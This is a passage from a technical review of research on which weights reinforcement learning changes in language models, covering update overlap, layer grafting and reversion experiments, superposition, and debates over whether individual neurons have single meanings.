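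Separate training runs do not always diverge this much. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained each starting model separately on two data mixtures, one with science and one without. The cosine between the two updates was 0.52 for Granite and 0.62 for another model, Nemotron-H. However, the mixtures shared much of their data, and mid-training changed the weights hundreds of times more than RL did.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) compared two chess models that learned from the same reward but reasoned differently. One wrote out its reasoning in words. The other, a latent-reasoning model, fed some of its internal activations back in as input instead of turning them into text. RL raised the share of legal moves from 38 to 52 percent in the first and from 48 to 61 percent in the second. Both also stopped making false claims of checkmate on a set of 100 positions. Yet the cosine similarity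 between their weight updates was only 0.034. It averaged 0.052 in the first 27 layers and −0.011 in the last 13.

Kshirsagar interprets the small positive cosine as a real but modest resemblance, because unrelated updates in so many dimensions should have a cosine very close to zero. But both runs trained LoRA adapters that descended from the same SFT adapter, which may have confined their updates to related directions. The cosines for single matrices ranged from −0.205 to 0.240, much further from zero than one would expect from unrelated directions in the full space. The comparison also involved only one run of each kind, with different starting checkpoints, learning rates and numbers of steps, so it can't show how much the updates would vary with the seed alone.

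Two updates can also share an important direction despite having a low cosine. If two updates of the same size each consist of an identical part and an unrelated part, their cosine equals the identical part's share of the energy. In the DAPO models that Cai and colleagues studied, the strongest component had only about 3.7 percent of the energy, but it could recover the trained models' performance when scaled up. Two such models could share this component completely and still have a cosine of only about 0.037. Comparing the strongest components separately would show whether this happens. It is less likely in the chess result, because the latent-reasoning model's update was concentrated in about 2.5 directions per matrix on average.

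*Sparsity Curse* also tested whether the updates were compatible by averaging the weights of trained models. On the MATH problems, the two 7B models scored 72.5 and 80.1 percent, but the averaged model scored 63.0 percent, below the starting model's 71.5 percent. If opposite changes had only cancelled out, the averaged model would have matched the starting model, so cancellation alone cannot explain the lower score. The result needs checking because two different averages of 1.5B models have identical scores, to the second decimal place, on both of the paper's mathematics tests.

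### Getting the same result from different weights

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* suggests that the model may not need to change those particular weights, since training almost any random 1 percent of the weights worked as well as training all of them. The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on mathematics and a half-billion-weight one trained to alphabetize names over two turns of conversation.

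The average Jaccard index between masks was about 0.005, as expected for random masks of that size, so the low overlap is a result of the design. The finding is that such different sets of weights could all produce the improvement.

The paper explains this by the small number of directions that affect the model's answers. In the smaller model, the gradients had an effective rank of about 44, meaning that about 44 directions accounted for most of their variation. If each direction is spread over many weights, a large random set of weights should be able to move the model along all of them. This may explain why many sets work, but it does not predict how large a set must be. Performance fell sharply when only about 0.01 percent of the weights could change, even though that is still about 49,000 weights in this model, more than a thousand times the number of directions.

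With random masks, these small models needed a learning rate 100 times higher than in full training and collapsed more often, so ordinary runs may still favour particular weights. But they may do so only because those weights are the easiest to change at a low learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues reproduced nearly the same model by retraining with only one mask, but their experiment doesn't rule out this explanation because it used the same data and settings both times.

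The evidence that different updates produce the same function is also limited. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* compares test scores, but two models with the same score may solve different problems or make different mistakes. A stricter test would compare the probabilities the models give to the same answers, especially on tasks outside the training data.

### What repeated runs could establish

A more informative study would train one starting model several times on each of two unrelated tasks, changing only the seed within each task, and measure overlap against the size-matched baseline. If runs on the same task overlapped more than runs on different tasks, the task would help explain which weights change. Otherwise, the weight positions they share would reflect the starting model and the optimizer. The comparison of seeds and data by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that the overlap comes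 from the starting model, but it relies on single pairs of runs that changed very different numbers of weights.

Averaging the updates from repeated runs could also help interpretability researchers isolate the part the updates share, because the unrelated parts would partly cancel. If the shared part had 3.4 percent of the energy in each run, as a cosine of 0.034 would suggest under the simple model above, it would have about half of the energy in an average of 30 runs. That many runs would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

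A weight change may have the same sign in every run and still only make the answers longer. A model may also need a change that appears in no other run.

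## Does moving or undoing the changed weights move the behaviour?

Grafting changed weights into another model or reverting them can show which changes produce a new behaviour, which comparing runs can't do. But so far researchers have mostly moved whole layers, one type of matrix or the strongest SVD components. Several of these experiments also moved changes made by SFT, so it matters in each case how the donor, the model that supplied the weights, was trained.

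### Grafts, reversions and layer swaps

If a mask $M$ marks the weights to move, the graft and the reversion are

$$W_{\text{graft}}=W_0+M\odot\Delta W,\qquad W_{\text{rev}}=W_{\text{RL}}-M\odot\Delta W,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Grafting one set of changes gives exactly the same model as reverting all the others. But grafting a set and reverting that same set give different models, which answer different questions.

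If a graft produces the behaviour, the changes in $M$ are sufficient for it, given everything already in the starting model. If a reversion removes the behaviour, those changes are necessary for it, given everything else in the trained model. If RL gave a model two independent ways of checking its arithmetic, each would be sufficient but not necessary. If the model instead needed one change to notice a mistake and another to correct it, each change would be necessary but not sufficient on its own.

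A layer swap builds a model from the layers of two others. For a chosen set of layers $S$,

$$W_\ell=\begin{cases}W_\ell^{\text{donor}} & \text{if } \ell\in S\\ W_\ell^{\text{host}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the host is the donor's starting model, this is a graft of whole layers. Many researchers use a different host, such as a chat model from the same family, and then the swap also carries over differences that existed before RL:

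$$W^{\text{donor}}-W^{\text{host}}=(W_0-W^{\text{host}})+\Delta W.$$

Researchers can copy activations instead of weights. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares the two methods on checkpoints from pretraining. Copying the output of an attention head from a late checkpoint into an early one shows whether that output is enough to produce the behaviour on a particular prompt. Copying the head's weights is a harder test, because the head has to compute a useful output from the early model's activations.

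The method of grafting selected weights goes back to *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi et al., 2023). They looked for a small set of weights that, when grafted, gave nearly the same loss on a task as the fully fine-tuned model. They found the set with an optimizer, starting from the weights that had moved furthest. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) added a penalty that keeps the set small and reports similar accuracy on twelve language tasks. The models were small and each was fine-tuned on one labelled task, so the results are about supervised training. The method also shows only that some small set is sufficient, because the optimizer would return one set even if thousands of others worked as well.

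### What a fair comparison needs

Even a random part of an update should have some effect. For a small update, the log-probability of an answer shifts by roughly

$$\sum_i M_i\,g_i\,\Delta W_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to weight $i$. If $M$ selects a random tenth of the changes, the expected shift is a tenth of the full one, and multiplying the selected changes by ten restores it on average, with some added noise. So a graft of a chosen tenth is informative only if it beats random tenths. The random masks should select the same number of weights from each matrix and have the same norm, since a mask of the largest changes contains more of the update.

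Researchers also need to test the model on unrelated tasks, such as translation or factual recall. If undoing the weight changes lowers its mathematics score by damaging the model in general, its scores on those tasks should fall too.

Parts of an update may also work differently together than apart. If $f$ is the score after grafting a set of changes, the interaction between two sets $A$ and $B$ is

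$$I=f(A\cup B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\varnothing),$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the score with no graft. When $I$ is far from zero, no fixed share of the improvement belongs to $A$ or $B$ alone.

A last control removes the side effects of training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used it on models that had learned a new belief from a mix of special documents and ordinary text. Before grafting, the researchers subtracted the weights of a control model trained only on the ordinary text, leaving the changes that came from the special documents. An RL equivalent might be a control run with the same prompts and settings but random rewards.

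### Swapping layers between two code models

In competitive programming, a program has to give the right answers and run fast enough. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used RL to train several copies of a 32-billion-weight code model from one SFT checkpoint. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser rewards ignored the tests with long inputs, so a slow brute-force program could earn the full reward.

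On hard problems, with three seeds per reward, 17.3 percent of programs ran out of time or memory under a loose reward and 8.7 percent did under the strict one, but the share that crashed or gave wrong answers rose from 37.5 to 49.0 percent. The share of problems solved hardly changed. Some of the slow programs also had hidden bugs, but the trade-off remained when Zheng and colleagues reclassified them.

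They then studied the difference between a loose-reward model and a strict-reward model. Both came from RL, so this isn't the usual weight difference from the starting model. Because the two runs shared a starting point, it equals one RL update minus the other:

$$W_{\text{strict}}-W_{\text{loose}}=\Delta W_{\text{strict}}-\Delta W_{\text{loose}}.$$

Changes common to both runs cancel out, leaving the effect of the reward mixed with random differences between the runs.

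The squared change is spread almost evenly across layers 2 to 63, and only layers 0 and 1 contain much less. The difference is also spread over many directions, since the ten largest singular values account for only 10 to 19 percent of the energy in each layer. That is still far more than the roughly 1 percent they would account for in a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

The behaviour is much more localized. When Zheng and colleagues swapped layers 16 to 47, the middle half of the network, the hybrid model moved the full distance along the trade-off, or slightly further. Swapping only layers 24 to 31 produced about half of the shift in timeouts. Swapping the first 16 or last 16 layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six.

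Swapping the last 16 layers had almost no effect, even though they contain nearly twice as much squared change as layers 24 to 31, so the size of the weight change can't explain the result. Swapping the middle layers worked in both directions, making the strict model behave more like the loose one and the loose model more like the strict one. The hybrids still solved 32.8 to 37.4 percent of the hard problems, which rules out general damage as the cause.

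This is the best evidence so far that a researcher could set aside much of an RL weight difference when studying one behaviour. The part that remains is still large, at 32 layers, or eight for half of the effect. The spread-out, high-rank part of the difference may also be mostly random drift between the two runs. If so, the change that matters could be much more compact than it appears from the spectrum. Grafting only the ten strongest components in layers 16 to 47 would test this.

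Zheng and colleagues also added different amounts of the whole difference. Amounts between zero and the full difference gave intermediate behaviour. Adding more than the full difference reduced time and memory failures below the strict model's level but caused more wrong answers. At twice the full difference, the model's correct programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems both models solved. Very large amounts broke the output format.

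*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied the same kind of scaling to an ordinary RL update of Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without writing out its thinking first. With the update scaled up and thinking turned off, the model's accuracy on AIME problems came close to its accuracy in thinking mode. It also began to write the marker that closes a block of thinking, although it had never opened one. This suggests that RL partly let the existing thinking mode leak into the non-thinking mode. But scaling an entire update doesn't show which weights were responsible.

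### Early, middle and late layers in visual reasoning

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, swapped layers between models that answer questions about images. They put layers from RL-trained models into the SFT models from which RL had started, so each swap transfers only changes made by RL. They divided the network into early, middle and late thirds and built every combination for three published training recipes.

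One test measures the link between vision and reasoning. A model passes an item if it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description paired with a black image. Another test uses text-only mathematics problems. The table shows the change from the SFT model in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Layers copied from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner: link | OpenMMReasoner: reasoning | MMR1: link | MMR1: reasoning | Revisual: link | Revisual: reasoning |
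|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2 | −5 | +10 | +19 | 0 | +4 |
| Middle | +3 | +2 | +6 | −4 | +4 | +5 |
| Late | +3 | −5 | +4 | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Early and middle | +8 | 0 | +4 | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Early and late | 0 | −5 | +11 | +12 | −5 | +7 |
| Middle and late | +4 | +3 | +5 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| All | +6 | 0 | +8 | +2 | +3 | +7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the middle and late layers hold the transferable improvement, because copying them together raised both scores in all three recipes. But copying the early and middle layers never lowered either score, and the average gains were similar, at 4.7 points on the link and 2.3 on reasoning, compared with 4.0 and 2.7 for the middle and late layers. The hybrid with the early and middle layers copied in is the same model as the RL model with its late layers reset, and resetting those layers barely lowered the scores on average.

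For MMR1, copying only the early layers raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79 percent, even though the complete RL model scored only 62. Copying only the late layers added 4 points, and copying both sets added 12, which is 11 less than the sum of their separate gains. Either the parts of this update interfere with each other or the scores are noisy. Every score is a whole percentage, which is consistent with a test of 100 items, and a test that small would have a sampling error of 4 or 5 points. For two of the recipes, full RL improved reasoning by 2 points or less, so there was hardly any gain to trace to particular layers.

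Li and colleagues also froze one third of the layers at a time during RL. Freezing the late layers kept most of the gain on two tests. In their table, the SFT model scored 21 percent on the link and 26 percent on reasoning, ordinary RL reached 29 and 34, and RL with frozen late layers reached 27 and 34. They nevertheless say that freezing these layers eliminated the improvement. Scores on the broader benchmarks were mixed. Freezing is also a weaker test of necessity than reversion, because the optimizer can adapt the other weights to the restriction, as in the retraining experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues.

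### Choosing layers by their activations

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, used a method from brain imaging to choose which layers to graft. They ran the same mathematics problems through a base model and a reasoning model, and measured how similar the activations in each part of each model were to those in every other part. They reduced these similarities to one coordinate per layer and picked the run of consecutive layers where the coordinate differed most between the two models. Then they copied these layers, 15 to 35 percent of the network, into a chat model from the same family.

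Only some of the donors had any RL. The two Qwen donors and the Llama donor were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 through SFT. The three Ministral donors had SFT followed by RL and preference optimization. The hosts were chat models, not the donors' starting points, so even the Ministral grafts combined several stages of training.

Across the six hosts, the grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 points on a set of 87 mathematics problems, 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025. Grafts of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average. They also kept 82.2 percent of the answers the host already got right, compared with 91.9 percent for the chosen layers.

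As in the code models, the amount of weight change was a poor guide. Across layers, it had almost no correlation with the movement in activations (median −0.014 over twelve comparisons). When Lee and colleagues placed grafts at the peaks of weight change instead, average accuracy was lower in all 18 combinations of host and test. This is a problem for any attempt to find the important part of an update from the weights alone.

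The evidence is weaker for donors trained with RL. For the three Ministral models, the chosen layers beat the average of other positions in all nine comparisons, but the 95 percent interval excluded zero in only four, three of which came from the smallest model. The graft for the eight-billion-weight Ministral model raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 7.5 points, but it made predictions less like the donor's than grafts at other positions did. The grafted Ministral models also solved some problems that neither the host nor the donor could solve. So a graft can help without transferring the donor's behaviour, perhaps by disturbing the host in a useful way.

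An experiment with a medical version of Llama shows why it matters to undo weight changes as well as copy them. Copying layers 13 to 18 from the medical model into its parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2 to 69.6 percent. Resetting the same layers in the medical model to the parent's weights changed its accuracy from 73.0 to 73.8 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The changes to these layers were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, but the medical model kept all of it without them. A researcher who only copied the layers might have concluded that they store the model's medical knowledge, and one who only reset them might have dismissed them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RL, but a redundant change from RL would give the same result.

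### Transplanting the output projection

A researcher can also move one type of matrix throughout the network, rather than a range of layers. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) focused on the output projection, the output matrix of each layer's attention part. In their comparisons of 14- and 32-billion-weight models, this matrix had changed at least twice as much as any other type. They proposed that it is the most important module for reasoning.

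The donors were distilled models, trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, replacing only the output projections with the donor's raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7 to 20 percent, close to the donor's 23.3 percent. Replacing either the query, key and value matrices or the feed-forward matrices lowered accuracy to zero.

The transplant raised the number of correct answers from two to six out of 30. In models with around seven billion weights or more, it still made answers longer but no longer notably improved performance on hard mathematics. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the normalization weights, but transplanting those as well didn't help.

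The failed transplants are also hard to interpret. With the donor's feed-forward matrices, the host model repeated a few words for thousands of tokens. This shows that those matrices don't work with the host's other weights, but the changes to them may still have mattered in the donor, where everything else had changed too.

For larger models, Shao and Wu instead used SFT to train only selected parts. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, they trained the output projections, the normalization weights, and the input and output token embeddings. The result matched full training on AIME 2024, at 36.7 percent, but scored 52.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, where full training scored 59.1 percent. They didn't compare this with training an equally large set of other weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* found that RL can succeed with a random 1 percent of the weights, so without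 that comparison, good results from training one module don't show that the module has a special role.

### Moving the strongest direction into another model

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments with the most thorough controls on direction and size, in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*. They trained text-only donor models with DAPO and used vision-language models that had never had this RL as hosts. They kept the checkpoint from which RL began, so they could separate the RL update from earlier differences between donor and host. They then reduced each matrix's update to its strongest SVD component and scaled that component to the full update's norm, as Cai and colleagues had done within a single model.

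The table shows scores for the main host, Qwen3-VL-8B, on two sets of visual mathematics questions. For every row, Ji and colleagues added 5 percent of the weight differences listed there.

| What they added to the host | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 42.0% |
| Pre-RL difference only | 74.7% | 41.5% |
| Full RL update only | 76.1% | 44.5% |
| Strongest direction of the RL update only | 79.2% | 50.2% |
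| Pre-RL difference and full RL update | 76.7% | 45.3% |
| Pre-RL difference and strongest direction | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| Pre-RL difference and random directions (average of ten) | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Pre-RL difference and weakest direction | 73.1% | 39.6% |

The random and weakest directions had the same norm as the strongest one, so neither size nor low rank explains the gain. The strongest direction without rescaling reached 78.5 percent on MathVista even when the researchers tuned its strength, so a better choice of scale doesn't explain the gain either. Using 16 directions instead of one lowered the score from 81.0 to 78.3 percent. The pre-RL difference lowered the MathVista score by 0.3 points on its own but raised it by 1.8 points when combined with the strongest direction.

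The effect also appears with training methods other than RL. On MathVista, the strongest direction beat the full update by 4.3 points with RL donors, 2.6 with on-policy distillation, 1.2 with ordinary distillation and 0.9 with SFT. On the other two host models the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared or reversed on some tests.

The size of the gains is surprising because the models used bf16, and rounding could erase much of such a small addition. At Zhu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.000001, 120 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.00012. Five percent of that is 0.000006, which is too little to change the stored value of most weights above about 0.003. Some entries of a rank-one update are several times larger than average, and a higher learning rate would leave more of the update intact. It would be worth checking how many stored weights differ between the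 host and the grafted model before interpreting these directions.

### Where an edit works and where the mechanism is

Even a well-controlled graft may not reveal the mechanism. Suppose an early layer detects a type of programming problem, a middle layer favours brute force or a faster method, and later layers write the program. Changing the middle layer could switch the model from one method to the other. But the knowledge of both methods might be in weights that RL never changed, in which case the graft would locate the switch but not the algorithm.

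*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) raises a related objection to research on where models store facts. Researchers often tested a proposed location by editing it and checking whether the model's answer changed. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that edits have a larger effect where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit.

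The later grafting experiments answer some of this. Zheng and colleagues swapped layers in both directions and compared them with layers elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found that their chosen layers did better on average than many other positions. But in the medical model, a reasoning graft improved mathematics most at layers 10 to 17. The layers chosen from activations, 15 to 22, gave a smaller improvement but kept 91 percent of the model's correct medical answers, compared with 86 percent for layers 10 to 17. The best location therefore depends on whether one measures the gain in mathematics or the loss of correct medical answers.

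Knowing where an edit works may be enough to control a model, but to interpret the model, a researcher would also need to find out what the edited layers receive as input and how later layers use their output.

### The test that the update mask still needs

No published study appears to have grafted or reverted parts of the element-level RL mask and compared them with properly matched random masks. In the closest experiments, Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. applied their masks only during training, and Oh et al. reverted modules and directions rather than individual weights.

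Ji and colleagues compared several ways to merge models, including two that select individual entries of a weight difference. TIES keeps the largest entries and resolves conflicting signs, while DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest. On the main host, both scored within 0.7 points of merging without selection on all five tests. We would expect this if many different subsets of entries could produce the improvement. But merging without selection improved the scores by only 1 to 3.3 points, so these tests can't easily distinguish a good subset from a bad one.

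A direct test would take little compute because it needs no training. A researcher could take a public model whose scores rose sharply with RL and group its changed weights by the size of the change and the starting size of the weight. They could copy each group's trained values into the starting model, restore its starting values in the trained model, and compare the results with those for random groups of changed weights matched in number, matrix, starting size and norm. Copying stored values adds no rounding error, but scaling a group up does, so the scaled versions should run in 32 bits.

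Another control would keep the mask and shuffle the changes among its positions within each matrix. If the real update worked and the shuffled one failed, the positions alone would not explain the effect, and any explanation would also have to include the signs and sizes of the changes. If a small group passed all of these tests on mathematics without affecting unrelated tasks, it would be the first good evidence that the element-level mask contains a compact, separable part of what RL taught the model.

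## Can a few changed weights stand for a single concept?

Whether a group of changed weights can stand for one concept depends on how the model represents concepts. If each concept had its own coordinate in the activations, a researcher could look up which two concepts a changed weight connects. But if concepts share coordinates, changing one weight affects many concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to share coordinates. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features into a shorter list of activations and then rebuild the original list:

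$$h=Dx,\qquad y=\operatorname{ReLU}(D^{\top}h+b).$$

Here $x$ contains the strength of each feature, $h$ contains the activations, and each column of $D$ is the direction for one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants that the network also learns.

In one experiment, the network had two activations to represent five features of varying importance. When the features occurred often, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that features in the same toy model can all be at right angles to one another only if there are no more of them than dimensions. Overlapping features interfere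 only when they occur together, so rare features can share dimensions with little interference.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot products between these arrows show how much the features interfere. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the table of them the interference matrix:

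$$D^{\top}D=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first feature is present, the toy network calculates 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features (taking $b$ as zero), and ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first and second are both present, it calculates 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength.

Now suppose that the next layer multiplies these two activations by a 2-by-2 weight matrix, and RL adds 0.1 to the top-left weight. The layer's first output changes by 0.1 times the first activation, so it rises by 0.1 when the first feature is present and falls by 0.05 when either of the others is. The update mask has only one nonzero entry, but the layer's response to all three features has changed.

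Suppose instead that the layer should respond differently only to the second feature, by adding $0.1f_2$ to its output. The natural change is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another:

$$\Delta W=0.1\,f_2f_2^{\top}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.025&-0.043\\-0.043&0.075\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $\Delta W$ has one direction and a clear purpose, but all four of its entries are nonzero. It also leaks, because when the first or third feature is present, the layer adds $-0.05f_2$, which is half the intended change in the opposite direction. No other choice of $\Delta W$ would avoid the leak. The three arrows add up to zero, so the changes in the layer's responses to them must also add up to zero, and one response can't change alone. A later ReLU might remove the unwanted part.

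So a sparse change need not be one concept, and one concept need not be a sparse change.

In a real model, the leak to any one feature would usually be much smaller, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If each feature has entries of about 1/64, positive or negative, in all 4,096 coordinates, adding 0.1 to a single weight changes the response to every feature by about 0.0016, so the change doesn't favour any of them. To change the response to one feature by 0.1, training could move all 4,096 weights in one row of the weight matrix by 0.0016 each, with signs that match the feature's entries. The response to an unrelated feature would then typically change by about 0.0016.

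Suppose only 760 of those 4,096 changes remained, roughly the number per row in the smaller Tulu model. The response to the intended feature would change by about 0.019 and the response to an unrelated one by about 0.0007, so the intended effect would still be about 28 times larger. A sparse weight difference can therefore contain a concept even if it keeps only a scattered sample of the entries in a dense change. But the concept is in the combined signs and sizes of hundreds of entries, so a researcher would not find it by looking at them one at a time.

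The toy model has known limits. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of its properties carry over to real networks.

### Where a single coordinate could have a meaning

Even without superposition, some coordinates in a transformer are arbitrary. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating that list and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads it would leave the model's outputs the same, apart from some details of normalization, but each new coordinate would be a mixture of thousands of old ones. Elhage and colleagues say that such activations have no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes the individual coordinates special.

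The feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the model's answers. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

An attention head applies no nonlinear function to the coordinates between its value and output matrices, so Zhu and colleagues could rotate one matrix and undo the rotation in the other. The query and key matrices allow fewer rotations in many models, because these models mark a token's position by rotating fixed pairs of query and key coordinates, and any other rotation has to be compatible with that.

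| Matrices | Coordinates that could have a fixed meaning | Coordinates that are arbitrary | Smallest part to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward (gate, up and down) | Neurons | Residual stream | One neuron's weights in all three matrices |
| Value and output | None | Residual stream and the head's internal values | The product of the two matrices for one head |
| Query and key | Pairs of coordinates that mark position | Residual stream | The product of the two matrices for one head |
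| Token embedding | Tokens | Residual stream | One token's list of weights |

A mask therefore needs a different interpretation in each kind of matrix. In the value and output matrices, the mask depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating a head's internal coordinates in the same way before and after RL would change neither model's answers, but it would turn a sparse difference into a dense one. The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found in these matrices run along those coordinates, so a stripe does not necessarily correspond to a concept. Comparing the product of the two matrices before and after RL would be safer, because such rotations leave the product unchanged.

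Each entry in a feed-forward matrix connects a neuron to a residual stream coordinate. The neuron may have a meaning, but the coordinate has none of its own. A researcher can see from a changed entry in the up matrix which neuron changed, and can group the changes by neuron, but can't break them down any further by position.

For the smaller Tulu model, this would give about 459,000 neurons to study instead of 1.5 billion changed weights. But the changes are so widely spread that the mask would not show which neurons matter. The neurons also account for only about 70 percent of the model's weights, and most of the rest are in attention and the token embeddings. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to need several tools. He considers the feed-forward part fairly sparse and tractable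 already, but expects attention to need parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler parts.

### The case that most neurons have one job

Grouping changed weights by neuron helps only if neurons have meanings that people can describe. Researchers first tried to explain a network neuron by neuron with InceptionV1, an image recognition model from 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that neurons responding to unrelated things hindered this work, and that researchers suspected superposition. Neurons in language models looked even harder to explain. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7 percent.

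Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. He works at Goodfire and helped produce much of the evidence. He co-authored early research on InceptionV1 and founded the OpenAI project that obtained the 1.7 percent figure.

One of the most famous examples was an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

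His retraining experiments are more persuasive than a new label for one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, not mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller version used one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided into separate neurons.

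In the simplest version of the toy model, features are independent of one another, so a network that runs short of space can only drop features or overlap them. Real concepts are often related, and a network can also save space by merging similar ones into a broader concept, which this version doesn't capture.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately, calling each side a pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were still unexplained. He thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually extend an existing meaning. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

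*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tests how well such descriptions predict a neuron's activity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicting the neuron's strong activations token by token undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching it off.

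These are better tests than asking whether a label sounds right, because people can find something in common among almost any set of examples. But random text is an easy comparison. The label "Colorado" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded to mountains in general. Comparing them with passages about other mountainous places would be a harder test.

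Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar signs that neurons are useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

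One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated subjects, but it has a single, simple effect on the output.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

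Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on what counts as a single concept and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why different things activate the same neuron. The blogger thezvi quotes another of his examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to some web addresses encoded in Base64 (a way of writing text as letters and digits) and to some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

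Thezvi also warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7 to 90 percent, because the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata later went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, and found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Most of the increase must therefore come from the new tools and definitions, though it is unclear how much each contributed. The choice of judge also matters. When Ward and colleagues had a language model label neurons in the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-32B, it found a single clear meaning in only about a fifth of them.

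Sparsity also looks different when researchers test more models. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the router's chosen networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining a single token could involve a very long list of neurons.

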